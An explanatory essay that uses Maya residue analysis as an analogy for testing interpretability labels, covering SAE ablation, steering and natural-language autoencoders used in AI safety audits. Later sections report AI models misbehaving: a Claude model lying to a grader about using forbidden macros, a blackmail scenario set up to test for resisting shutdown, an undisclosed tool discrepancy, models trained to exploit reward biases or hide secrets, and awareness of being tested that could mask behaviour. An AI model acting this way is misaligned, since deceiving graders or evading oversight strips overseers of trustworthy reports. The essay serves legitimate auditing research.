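Most scores for labels test the label against when a feature is active. Removing the feature tests what it does, which is a separate question. Similarly, an epigrapher can correctly read "his cup for cacao" on a Maya vessel without knowing whether anyone ever put cacao in it. To find out, someone has to scrape the inside and look for traces of cacao.

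### A pot of cacao and a flask of tobacco

In 1984 archaeologists were working on royal tombs at Río Azul, in northeastern Guatemala. One pot from Tomb 19 has a stirrup-shaped handle and a locking lid, and the Los Angeles County Museum of Art (2005) dates it to AD 480. David Stuart published a study of the glyphs on a vessel from the tomb in 1986, and in the title of a 1988 article he called the pot with the locking lid a "cacao pot". Chemists at Hershey, the chocolate company, published their analysis of the residues in 1989.

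Hall, Tarka and colleagues (1990) reported in *Cacao Residues in Ancient Maya Vessels from Rio Azul, Guatemala* that they believed two of the glyphs spelled "cacao" and that the residue contained theobromine and caffeine, stimulants found in cacao. The dates suggest that the reading came first and the chemical analysis tested it, but they don't show when each side learned of the other's results.

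The chemists used liquid chromatography, which pushes a dissolved sample through a packed column. Substances come out at different times, so a chemist can compare a residue's timing with that of pure theobromine. According to Athena Review, the residue was identified as cacao because cacao is the only known Mesoamerican product with both stimulants. *New light on the use of Theobroma cacao by Late Classic Maya* (Ford, Williams and de Vries 2022) points out that two kinds of holly also contain both, and that people in North America brewed them into "black drink". But these hollies grow in the southeastern United States, so they make a cacao identification much less certain for pots found there than for those from a tomb in Guatemala.

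Testing for traces of cacao at a chocolate company risks contamination. Dust, sandpaper and cotton balls can also carry cacao's stimulants, according to Ford and colleagues. But Hall and colleagues found the stimulants in only some of the residues from the tomb, and contamination in the laboratory would probably have affected the others too.

The match is still weaker evidence for the reading than it looks. Four vessels from the tomb had traces of cacao, and only one has the word on it. Suppose a correct reading would produce a match 90% of the time. If mourners had put cacao in half of the pots, even a misread pot would match half the time, and the match would multiply the odds that the reading is correct by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If they had put cacao in one pot in twenty, the match would multiply those odds by 18. Hall and colleagues were right that residues are a new way to verify a reading,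 but we also need to know how often cacao turns up in pots without the word.

The tobacco flask, now in the Library of Congress, is about two and a half inches wide and high. A painter working in the codex style decorated it around AD 700. The text on one side is *yotoot*, "the home of", and the text on the other is *u mahy*, "his (or her) tobacco". The sign *ma* is slightly worn, but a flask in Berlin has a parallel text about the tobacco of someone named Turtle Macaw.

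Here too, the label came before the chemical analysis. In *Maya Flasks*, Loughmiller-Cardinal and Zagorevski scraped off and discarded the surface of a crevice under a bump of clay, then took a sample from the crevice. They used two kinds of mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their weight and the pieces they break into. Both found nicotine, and one also found nicotine that had reacted with oxygen.

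The residue in the flask could have come from a collector's cigarettes. RPI's *Scientists Discover the First Physical Evidence of Tobacco in a Mayan Container* stresses that nobody had cleaned the inside of the flask, but an uncleaned flask would keep residue from modern smoke as well as from ancient tobacco. The sheltered crevice is better evidence against contamination, as is the absence of any substance produced by heat, which smoke should have left. A sample from the outside of the flask would have been a useful comparison, because smoke would have settled there too.

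Loughmiller-Cardinal and Zagorevski counted this as only the second Maya vessel whose contents matched its text. Many flasks are difficult to test because people reused them. Of the 75 flasks the two researchers examined, 53 had red pigment in or on them, perhaps from a funeral, and 11 of these had remains of something else underneath. A chemist who tested just the top layer would learn only what the flask held last.

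Tobacco also turns up in unexpected vessels. At Cotzumalhuapa, near Guatemala's Pacific coast, archaeologists banned tobacco while digging and handling the finds. Negrin, Chinchilla Mazariegos and colleagues (2024), in *Residue analysis suggests ritual use of tobacco at the ancient Mesoamerican city*, then tested seven vessels from buried offerings. They found nicotine in two cylindrical vases and a round one, but not in a miniature bottle, the kind of vessel scholars associate with tobacco. They found no cacao in any of the seven.

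Two more of the vases gave a possible nicotine signal with one method but none with the other, and Negrin and colleagues counted both as negative. With a looser rule, they would have reported nicotine in five of the seven.

### Seventy vases without cacao

The two famous matches do not seem typical of vessels whose rim texts mention cacao. In *Distinguishing the Uses, Functions, and Purposes of Classic Maya “Chocolate” Containers*, Loughmiller-Cardinal tested 70 cylinders, about half from excavations and half from museums and private collections, and found no cacao in any of them. She sampled the bottom and inside walls, and within the clay when she could. Sixty-one of the cylinders have writing, and the texts on at least 23 name a food or drink. She knew of no earlier study that had found cacao in a cylinder with a rim text.

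She concluded that these vases were not drinking cups, and she had other evidence for this. Maya potters fired their clay at low temperatures, which left it porous. When she filled replica cylinders, the clay soaked up 20–30% of the liquid, and some seeped through to the outside, where it could have damaged the paint. The insides of the ancient vases have no rings or stains from a drink, only light vertical scratches, which she thinks came from a wooden or bone tool. Some cylinders are also an odd shape for a cup, more than 30 cm tall and less than 10 cm wide. The few painted scenes of lords drinking show them using small vessels with little or no decoration.

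She suggests that the vases held dried cacao beans, which their owners could take out, grind and add to a drink in a plainer cup. She also thinks a vase may have worked like a deed, showing that its owner had a right to cacao.

The scratches are the most interesting evidence because chemical decay can't explain them. Loughmiller-Cardinal rules out animals, insects and natural wear as causes. But a person digging soil out of a vase with a wooden tool might leave similar marks, so it would help to know whether freshly excavated vases have them too.

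The bean theory is hard to test with residues. Loughmiller-Cardinal expects beans in their shells to leave little trace, so a vase that held them would look much like one that held nothing. Her best example is a vase from a royal tomb at Tikal, in which excavators could still see the seeds. But the seeds were in dried "soup-like" material, which could also be the remains of a drink.

She also has to explain why scribes wrote "drinking cup" on vessels that, in her view, nobody drank from. She suggests that the text refers to the contents, or to a drink that someone would make from them. This is hard to reconcile with the plates, on which scribes wrote "plate" instead of "cup", as they would if the text named the object it was on. Her comparison with a trophy is more promising, because people call a trophy a cup even if nobody drinks from it. The reading of *yuk'ib* could therefore be correct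 even if she is right about how people used the vases.

Loughmiller-Cardinal writes in her abstract that the vases were "never used for the consumption of liquid cacao beverage", but at the end she says only that she has no evidence of liquids in them and doubts that drinking from them was common. The second, weaker claim is closer to what her tests can support.

### What can 70 negatives show?

Suppose a proportion $p$ of all such vases would test positive. If the 70 were a random sample, the chance of getting no positives would be $(1-p)^{70}$. The largest $p$ that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

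$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/70} \approx 4.2\%$$

So we can be fairly confident that fewer than about 4% of such vases have cacao that this method can detect. For the 23 vases that name a food or drink, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 12%. Some of those 23 texts may mention only maize, in which case the limit for vases that name cacao would be higher. The sample also wasn't random, since Loughmiller-Cardinal chose complete or nearly complete vases, mostly from burials and other ritual settings.

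These limits are for detectable cacao. To get from there to what people put in the vases, we need to know how often the test finds cacao in a vase that really held it. If this detection rate is $s$, and a proportion $u$ of the vases held cacao, then $p = us$, and the upper limit on $u$ is the upper limit on $p$ divided by $s$:

| Detection rate | Upper limit on use, from all 70 vases | Upper limit on use, from the 23 |
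|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 12% |
| 50% | 8% | 24% |
| 20% | 21% | 61% |
| 10% | 42% | no limit |
| 4% | no limit | no limit |

If the test detects cacao only one time in ten, all 23 vases could have held it. Loughmiller-Cardinal's description of her methods includes neither a detection limit for cacao nor a test on a pot known to have held it. She also found no chilli, tobacco or other drugs in any of the 70 vases. She found maize particles, but too few to rule out contamination. The tests therefore confirmed nothing about what any vase had held. The simplest explanations are that the vases were all empty or that the method often misses residues. The same laboratory did find nicotine in the flask, so its equipment could detect at least one ancient stimulant in a sheltered spot.

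Chemists have found traces of cacao in vessels from Mexico that are more than 3,500 years old, but this doesn't show that such traces commonly survive. Science News' *The Original Cocoa Treat* credits one early discovery of cocoa to pots that had gone unwashed for 2,000 years, whereas dealers and museums have good reasons to wash a beautiful painted vase. Some vases may also have been put in graves unused, which would explain why they lack cacao and stains, but not why they have scratches.

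A control would help choose between these explanations. Suppose Loughmiller-Cardinal used her method on 20 vessels known from other evidence to have held cacao, and found it in 12. The detection rate would be about 60%, and the limit for the 23 vases would rise from 12% to 20%. With only 20 controls, the true detection rate could be as low as 36%, which would raise the limit to 34%. Even that limit would mean that most such vases had never held a cacao drink. If she found cacao in none of the 20, her 70 negatives would be almost no evidence that cacao had been absent.

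Vessels with known contents are rare, though the Tikal vase with visible seeds would be one. It would be easier to use replicas. Loughmiller-Cardinal had already made some to measure absorption, and she could fill others with a cacao drink, let them dry, wash half of them and test them all. Fresh cacao is presumably easier to detect than cacao buried for 1,200 years, so the detection rate for replicas would be the highest we could expect for ancient vessels.

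### Cacao in ordinary houses

Ford and colleagues' newer study shows how much the choice of test matters. They looked for cacao in 54 broken vessels from houses and public buildings around El Pilar, on the border of Belize and Guatemala. They reported it in 30, including 26 of the 40 vases and some of the bowls, jars and plates. The 30 included vessels from both small and large houses.

They relied on theophylline, a third stimulant, which they say is unique to cacao in Mesoamerica. They measured all three stimulants in 41 of the vessels:

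| Stimulant | Smallest detectable amount (picograms) | Vessels with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Theobromine | 228 | 0 of 41 |
| Caffeine | 85 | 25 of 41 |
| Theophylline | 52 | 18 of 41 |

If Ford and colleagues had tested only for theobromine, the substance that made the Río Azul pot famous, all 41 vessels would have tested negative. The calculation above would then have put the upper limit on the share of vessels with detectable cacao at 7%, even though the theophylline results suggest that 44% had held it.

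This result isn't fully secure either. Cacao contains more caffeine than theophylline, but seven of the 18 positive vessels had theophylline without detectable caffeine. Ford and colleagues explain that clay may absorb the stimulants unevenly and groundwater may wash them out at different rates. This is plausible, but it means the proportions can't help confirm that the source was cacao. Six of the 18 positives were also weak, with signals below 2. A signal had to exceed 1.5 to count, and a blank sample gave 1.11.

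The El Pilar study doesn't refute Loughmiller-Cardinal. Ford and colleagues don't mention any writing on their vases, which came from rubbish heaps and building fill rather than tombs. She could reply that the Maya drank from vases like these and kept the ones with rim texts for display. Penn Museum's *Finding the Chocolate* shows a cylinder with traces of theobromine and caffeine, so at least one cylinder held cacao, but the museum doesn't mention a text on it.

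The best test would be to use the laser method on vases with rim texts. But Ford and colleagues cut a cubic centimetre out of each sherd and ground it to powder, and few museums would allow that with a complete painted vase. Labelled vases that broke in antiquity would be easier to sample. Loughmiller-Cardinal notes that archaeologists have found many in rubbish heaps, including at Calakmul, and that nobody has tested them systematically.

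### Switching a feature off

Interpretability researchers don't have to look for traces, because they can ablate or steer a feature while the network is running. If $x$ is the model's activity and the feature has direction $d$ and activation $f$, then ablating it, or steering it to a new activation $g$, gives

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - f d \qquad\qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + (g - f)\,d$$

Everything else in $x$ stays the same, including whatever the SAE failed to copy. If researchers replaced $x$ with the SAE's imperfect copy, they could mistake the damage from its errors for an effect of the feature.

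Researchers then run the remaining layers and compare the output with that of an unchanged run. They also need to try a change of the same size in a random direction or that of an unrelated feature, because any change that large might disturb the output. This serves as a control, like testing pots that don't have the word "cacao" on them.

Munigety (May 2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ablated features of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a simple task. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to" and has to continue with "Mary". Munigety measured the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, and trained an SAE on the model's activity at the last word. For each of 16 names, the SAE had a feature with an average activation of 30 to 52 when that name was the right answer and 0 to 7 when it was the repeated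 name. A reasonable label for Mary's feature would be "Mary is the answer".

Munigety then ablated the ten features with the clearest preferences, one at a time. On sentences where a feature's own name was the answer, the difference in scores fell by 0.67 on average, from about 3.77 to 3.10. The odds of the right name over the wrong one therefore fell from

$$e^{3.77} \approx 43 \text{ to } 1 \qquad \text{to} \qquad e^{3.10} \approx 22 \text{ to } 1$$

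The effect is real and in the direction that the label predicts, but the model still strongly prefers the right name.

Munigety also found almost no effect on sentences with other answers, but a feature is probably close to zero on those sentences, so ablating it subtracts almost nothing. Subtracting a random direction of the same length on the "Mary" sentences would be a better control, but Munigety's ablation experiments don't include this.

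After Munigety ablated 15 features at once, the model still got 98.4% of the sentences right, and the average difference in scores fell only from 3.71 to 3.33. Munigety concludes that the network has other ways to do the task. That may be true, but this result is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The ten features listed by name are for ten different people, and removing the features for Tom, Jane and Sid has little bearing on a sentence whose answer is Mary. For any one sentence, the experiment probably removed only one important feature.

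### Labels that predict well and matter less

Munigety next reworded the sentences, for example to "After Mary and Tom arrived at the park, it was Tom who handed a book to". The ten features were still strongly active, with averages of 27 to 44, and still perfectly separated sentences with their name as the answer from sentences without that name. But the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the "Sid" feature it fell from 0.85 to 0.08, while for "Mary" it fell only from 0.92 to 0.74.

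The separation was perfect, but the test was easy because none of the negative sentences contained the name. A harder test would include negative sentences that repeat the name, so that it is the wrong answer. Still, the comparison shows that a label can accurately describe when a feature is active even when the feature loses most of its effect on the output.

Munigety also reports that the features with the strongest preference for their own name tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. If this is right, researchers who pick the cleanest-looking features are picking some of the less important ones. But ten features are too few to establish it, since a correlation that strong would turn up by chance about 9% of the time. Munigety writes that the three most selective features had the three smallest effects, but in the paper's table "Dan" has a smaller effect than "Adam",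 one of those three. Ablating "Sid" had an effect of 0.34 in this experiment and 0.85 on the original wording in the other one, so the ranking may not be stable.

Some features have no effect because later layers don't use them. The toy feature C from earlier has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the model's activity is (3, 4). Suppose the next layer computes only $0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2$. With C present, the result is

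$$0.8 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 4 = 0$$

With C ablated, the activity is (0, 0) and the result is still 0. C's label could predict its activation perfectly, and ablating C would still change nothing in that layer.

Researchers can also miss a feature's effect by measuring the wrong output, just as a chemist who tests only for cacao would miss maize gruel. For example, a feature for formal language might change the style of a whole letter without affecting whether the model gives "Mary" or "Tom" the higher probability.

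An SAE feature can also point in the right direction without being active at the right time. In *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders*, mohamed_bal (2026) studied a tiny network whose correct features were known, somewhat like a pot with known contents. In a deliberately weak SAE, 17 of the 22 features whose direction seemed to match a real feature never activated when that real feature was present alone. In the best SAE, this happened with two of 22. The results come from a toy network and were reported in a personal post, so they don't show how often this happens in a large model.

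Ablating one of these features does nothing because its activation is already zero. Steering it would probably still work, since steering adds the feature's direction whether or not the SAE would have used it. A researcher who only tried steering could easily conclude that the SAE had found the real feature.

### Backup routes

A feature can also matter even though ablating it has no effect. Suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, both carry the information that the answer is Mary, and a later layer uses whichever is stronger:

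$$y = \max(a, b)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, then $y$ is 1. Removing either one leaves $y$ at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0, so someone who ablated them separately would conclude that neither has any effect.

Testing features in pairs would reveal this, but there are a lot of pairs: 523,776 for the 1,024 features in Munigety's SAE, and nearly 600 trillion for an SAE with 34 million features. Pair tests could also miss a backup that involves a group of three. Researchers therefore have to guess which features could replace each other. Features with the same label are a sensible place to start, so the 101 that McCann found under "plural nouns" might be useful.

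An unusual effect is not enough to show that part of a model is a backup. Munigety also tested attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. Munigety ran the model on two sentences that differed only in their names, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how much of the difference in scores this restored. One head in layer 9 restored all of it (1.02, where 1 is the full difference). A head in layer 10 measured −0.54 on the same scale, and Munigety calls it a backup head.

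The negative score shows only that this head pushes against the right name. To show that the head is a backup, Munigety would have to switch off the main heads and see whether this one took over. The "backup" label may have come from earlier research on the same circuit, but this experiment doesn't test it.

An ablation has a detection rate, just as a residue test does. If researchers ablate 70 features and see no effect, they need to know how often the procedure detects a real effect. They could plant a feature with a known effect in a small network, add a backup that can take over when the feature is ablated, and check how often they detect the effect.

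### When any large push would do

Steering has the opposite problem, because it can produce an effect that has little to do with the label. Suppose a researcher amplifies a feature labelled "trucks" and 40 of the model's 100 answers change. If adding random vectors of the same length to the model's activations changes 35 answers, most of the 40 changes probably have nothing to do with trucks.

A better measure is the number of answers that mention trucks. If 40 do with the feature turned up and two do with a random push, the effect is specific to the label. The researcher should choose this measure before looking at the answers, since almost any set of 40 changed answers has something in common.

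A random direction is also a fairly easy comparison to beat, because later layers may hardly use most random directions, just as the toy layer above did not use C. A stricter test uses a real feature with a different label, since the network is more likely to respond to it. If turning up "ships" makes the model mention trucks as often as turning up "trucks" does, the label should probably be something like "transport".

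The size of the push matters as well. In the earlier example of promoted words, C at an activation of 1 multiplied the odds of "freight" over "the" by $e^2$, or about 7. At an activation of 10, it multiplies them by

$$e^{20} \approx 485 \text{ million}$$

The model would then write "freight" almost regardless of the prompt. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, this is poor evidence of what C does at its usual strength. A more informative experiment starts within the feature's normal range and increases the activation in small steps, comparing each step with a random push of the same length. If the specific effect appears early and the random pushes do little until much later, the feature probably has that effect in ordinary use.

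Even a specific effect doesn't prove that the SAE has found one of the network's own features, since Korznikov and colleagues could edit facts about as well with directions kept close to random ones as with ordinary SAE directions. A direction can be useful for controlling the output even if the network doesn't treat it as a separate feature.

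## Judging labels that safety decisions depend on

A researcher who labels a feature "trucks" when it responds to all road transport does little harm. A mistaken "deception" label could matter much more, because AI companies now use such labels when they test whether a model is safe. An auditor who trusts a wrong label could flag a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

Anthropic used plain-text readouts in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program claiming that it hadn't. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the readouts described this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. The program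 itself shows that the line is false, but the evidence about the motive comes from the readouts.

Auditors also want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and the auditors watch whether Claude resorts to blackmail. Good behaviour is less reassuring if Claude has recognised the story as fake. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this suspicion in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, though Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

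Readouts may become more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, similarly warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

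### From activity to text and back

A natural-language autoencoder has two parts, and researchers make both from copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer turns the model's activity into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into activity:

1. Researchers run the model on a passage and record its activity at one layer, on one token.
2. They insert these numbers into the verbalizer's prompt, where the numbers for a word would normally go.
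3. The verbalizer writes four or five short snippets describing them.
4. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces a new list of numbers.
5. The researchers compare the new list with the original.

During training, the verbalizer gets a higher reward when its description leads to a closer copy, and the reconstructor learns to make better copies from the descriptions it receives. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

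$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the real activity, $\hat{h}$ is the copy and $\bar{h}$ is the average activity over many passages. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the NLA's error is 3, the NLA scores 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

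The score does not require the description to be in readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers now begin by training both parts on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its initial style. They got these descriptions by showing Opus 4.5 a passage and asking what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. Opus 4.5 saw only the passage, not the model's activity, so an NLA is first trained on guesses about that activity.

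Even so, readouts have led to discoveries. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, Russian appeared in the readouts before the user had said anything obviously connected with Russia. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but still had their original foreign-language answers. These prompts are good evidence that the training data caused the problem, even if the readouts that prompted the search are unreliable.

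### Good copies from false descriptions

An NLA can score perfectly without writing anything true. Suppose a model's activity is 1 when a story contains a lamp and −1 when it contains a mirror. The verbalizer writes "mirror" for 1 and "lamp" for −1, and the reconstructor learns to turn "mirror" into 1 and "lamp" into −1, so it copies the activity exactly even though every description is false.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes like this in all five standard training runs on artificial stories and market scenes. Dingeto built the scenes from templates, so the correct content was always known. When Dingeto replaced a verbalizer's usual reconstructor with one that had never processed that verbalizer's text, the new reconstructor used little of the coded wording but still used the true claims.

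The NLAs trained on real text so far show little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the readouts, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the copies became only slightly worse. These changes should have done more damage if the readouts contained a code that depended on particular English words.

A more common problem is that the reconstructor may need only the general subject. If it uses "a text about dogs" and ignores the breed, then "greyhound" and "poodle" get the same reward, and training doesn't favor the true one. Dingeto tested this on a released NLA for the model Qwen 2.5 7B by changing one specific claim at a time. Copies made from the original readouts scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But changing a claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims.

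The 2% is a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that the reconstructor uses. In a related check, Dingeto recovered a topic known to be present in the activity only 28% of the time. If the main test misses claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 2.1/0.28 = 7.5%. A verbalizer can state a true detail that the reconstructor ignores, so this share doesn't measure how many claims are true. But because the reconstructor uses so few of the claims, a good copy is no evidence for the great majority of the details.

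*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether an NLA's reconstructor could pick out the right description of an activation. The reconstructor could compare each description with the real activation, which a human monitor can't do. It picked the right description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it picked correctly only 60.2% of the time.

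This second result comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is only about 1.5 standard errors above guessing. The test may also be harsher than it looks, because Denamganaï used the NLA's description as the true one, and NLAs make mistakes. If the claim that Denamganaï changed was already false, the reconstructor had to choose between two false claims, and we couldn't expect it to do better than chance.

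### How many of the statements are true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues split readouts from the Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check them against the passage. The passage supported 64% of the claims about its theme, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. Many false claims were close to the truth. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

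Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers trust recurring themes most. This is sensible, but ten readouts that mention Russian aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, because the same verbalizer wrote them all from activity that is probably similar at neighbouring tokens. The researchers also found that deleting a true claim degraded the copy more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

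Another group of researchers tested how much readouts depend on the guesses used at the start of training. They trained two NLAs for Qwen 2.5 7B. For one, Claude wrote its usual guesses about each passage. For the other, it wrote statements that were related to the passage but false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the passage:

| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
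|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims after training on the guesses | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Variance explained at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The second NLA made copies almost as good as the first one's, although more than 99% of its claims were wrong. This may be partly because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when it was trying to write falsehoods. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, which describes the end of the passage, explained 67% of the variance, so a small amount of true information may account for much of a copy's accuracy.

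The researchers also added to every guess a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. It disappeared from the readouts in fewer than 100 training steps, probably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training can evidently remove useless statements while leaving false ones in place.

These percentages come from small NLAs, so they don't apply to the Opus 4.6 NLA, whose claims were true much more often. Yet the Opus 4.6 NLA explained less of the variance (0.61), so we can't use variance explained to rank NLAs by how often their claims are true.

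As a remedy, Dingeto proposes changing how the model under study is trained. During training, simple linear predictors have to recover chosen facts from the model's activity, which encourages the model to keep those facts in an easily readable form. Researchers can then compare a readout with a separate linear probe. In a small language model, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time with this training and 82% without it. When Dingeto edited the text to fool the reconstructor, the figures were 95% and 51%.

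This works for facts that researchers can specify and check in advance, such as which words appear in a passage, but nobody has a comparable answer key for a model's intentions.

### Is a readout like a caption?

A readout beside a model's output looks a bit like a caption beside a figure on a Maya vase, except that the same painter usually made both the figure and the caption, and knew who the figure was supposed to be. The verbalizer describes activity that another model produced. It began as a copy of that model, which may help, but it was then rewarded in training for writing descriptions that a reconstructor could use.

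Coe's catalogue entries are a better comparison. Suppose Coe had trained a student to redraw vases from his descriptions. He writes "the Hero Twins before a lord of the underworld", and the student draws two handsome young men in front of an old god on a throne. The drawing matches the vase, so Coe's phrase contains enough information to recover the picture. But the young men could still be the Maize God and his brother.

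Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same distinction in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does in the model.

Like a scholar describing a picture, a verbalizer can also add something from memory that isn't in what it describes. Anthropic tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers. The model had learned about these biases from invented documents describing a fake Oxford study. An AI auditor had to discover that the model had learned about them. The auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one.

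This result is useful because the researchers knew the correct answer. But they had made the verbalizer from the same altered model, so it had also learned about the fake study. If a readout mentions Oxford, the information may come from the model's activity or from the verbalizer itself. An auditor who only wants to find out what the model has learned may not need to know which. The source matters if the auditor wants to claim that the model was using this information when it wrote a particular answer.

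One hypothetical check is to run the same verbalizer on activity from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that was never given the documents. If the output still mentions Oxford, the verbalizer is the more likely source.

### "Aware of being tested"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their readouts of test awareness in three ways. The readouts showed more awareness in tests than in ordinary use. Measured awareness also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from an internal direction for being tested. When Claude rewrote the prompts from eleven tests to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every test, though some changes were small enough to be noise.

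These checks make it unlikely that the suspicions in the readouts are random. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the checks don't establish that Claude believed it was being tested. Activity that represented artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would have changed in the same way. One readout that the researchers counted as showing awareness only described the text as consistent with the format of SWE-bench, which Claude could recognise without believing it was being tested.

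Readouts showed awareness of being tested in two of 50 ordinary transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding. Both conversations were about designing tests for AI, so the label had picked up talk about testing. These are published hard negatives, although there are only two.

The percentages need care too. The researchers took readouts at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the whole transcript as aware if any of the 50 showed awareness. If 0.6% of readouts did so, independently of each other, the share of transcripts counted as aware would be

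$$1 - 0.994^{50} \approx 26\%$$

That rate is for SWE-bench Verified, so it doesn't mean that Claude spent a quarter of its time suspecting a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using these rates only to compare settings.

The readouts can also miss awareness that Claude states in writing. In the blackmail test, they showed awareness less often than Claude wrote that it suspected a test, partly because they came from only 50 tokens of a long answer. But even readouts from tokens right next to the written suspicion showed no awareness of a test.

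A better test, also hypothetical, would separate exam-style format from the suspicion of being tested. Auditors could compare exam-style questions from students doing homework with casual requests that contain signs of a staged story, such as a suspiciously convenient secret. If the signal labeled "awareness" appears mostly in the homework questions, "exam-style text" would be a better label.

### A published "deception" case

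Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which readouts referred to deception. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number, although it had instructions to report results accurately.

The answer was correct, so any deception would have been about where it came from. The readouts suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before using the tool. Mentions of deception and of something being incorrect appeared only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone.

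They then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much features contribute to an output. The graph showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, and that the final answer depended more on this earlier result than on the tool's. This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 used its own answer, but weaker evidence about whether it was trying to hide the disagreement.

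The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the NLA could have missed a plan to deceive that was present before the answer. In the blackmail test, an NLA missed a suspicion right next to the place where the model wrote it down. The NLA also reads only one layer, and a plan could have been easier to detect in another.

An auditor could reasonably write from the published evidence: "Opus 4.6 gave an answer it had calculated itself and did not disclose that the tool disagreed. Readouts at the answer referred to deception, probably because the model had registered the discrepancy." The evidence does not establish whether Opus 4.6 intended to deceive the user.

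### Testing the label against its rivals

To test a label further, the auditor would need new cases in which rival labels lead to different predictions. This example audit and its results are hypothetical. Suppose the auditor finds a feature labelled "deception" and considers four other labels for it: talk about lying, deceit in fiction, role-play as a dishonest character, and a false statement the model has noticed.

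The auditor writes down what each label predicts before running any tests, then tries 100 examples of each of these five kinds of text:

- **Article:** an encyclopaedia explains the law on perjury.
- **Story:** a spy walks past a guard in a stolen uniform, without saying anything.
- **Role-play:** a user asks the model to play a crooked car dealer, and it makes false claims about a car.
- **Open report:** a tool returns the wrong sum, and the model tells the user about the mistake.
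- **Secret:** a model that researchers trained to hide a code word falsely tells a user that it doesn't know one.

| Text | Deceiving the user | Talk about lying | Deceit in fiction | Dishonest role-play | Noticed false statement | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | off | on | off | off | off | 6 of 100 |
| Story | off | off | on | off | off | 9 of 100 |
| Role-play | off | off | on | on | on | 72 of 100 |
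| Open report | off | off | off | off | on | 64 of 100 |
| Secret | on | off | off | off | on | 70 of 100 |

The pattern fits "noticed false statement" best. If the auditor had tested only the articles and the secrets, the feature would have looked like an excellent deception detector, at 70% against 6%, but it is active almost as often in the open reports, where the model is being honest.

The auditor needs to test the word "noticed" separately, and could do so by adding conversations in which the model repeats a common error it has learned as fact. The word is justified if the feature responds to false statements only when the model has information that contradicts them.

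The auditor could then reduce the feature's activation in the secret conversations. Suppose the model denies knowing the code word in 90 of 100 conversations before the change and in 50 after it. Changing an unrelated feature by the same amount leaves 88 denials. The auditor could now write: "This feature is active when a statement conflicts with information the model has, and it contributes to false denials in the model we tested." Calling it "the deception feature" would still be wrong, since it is also active when the model honestly reports a mistake.

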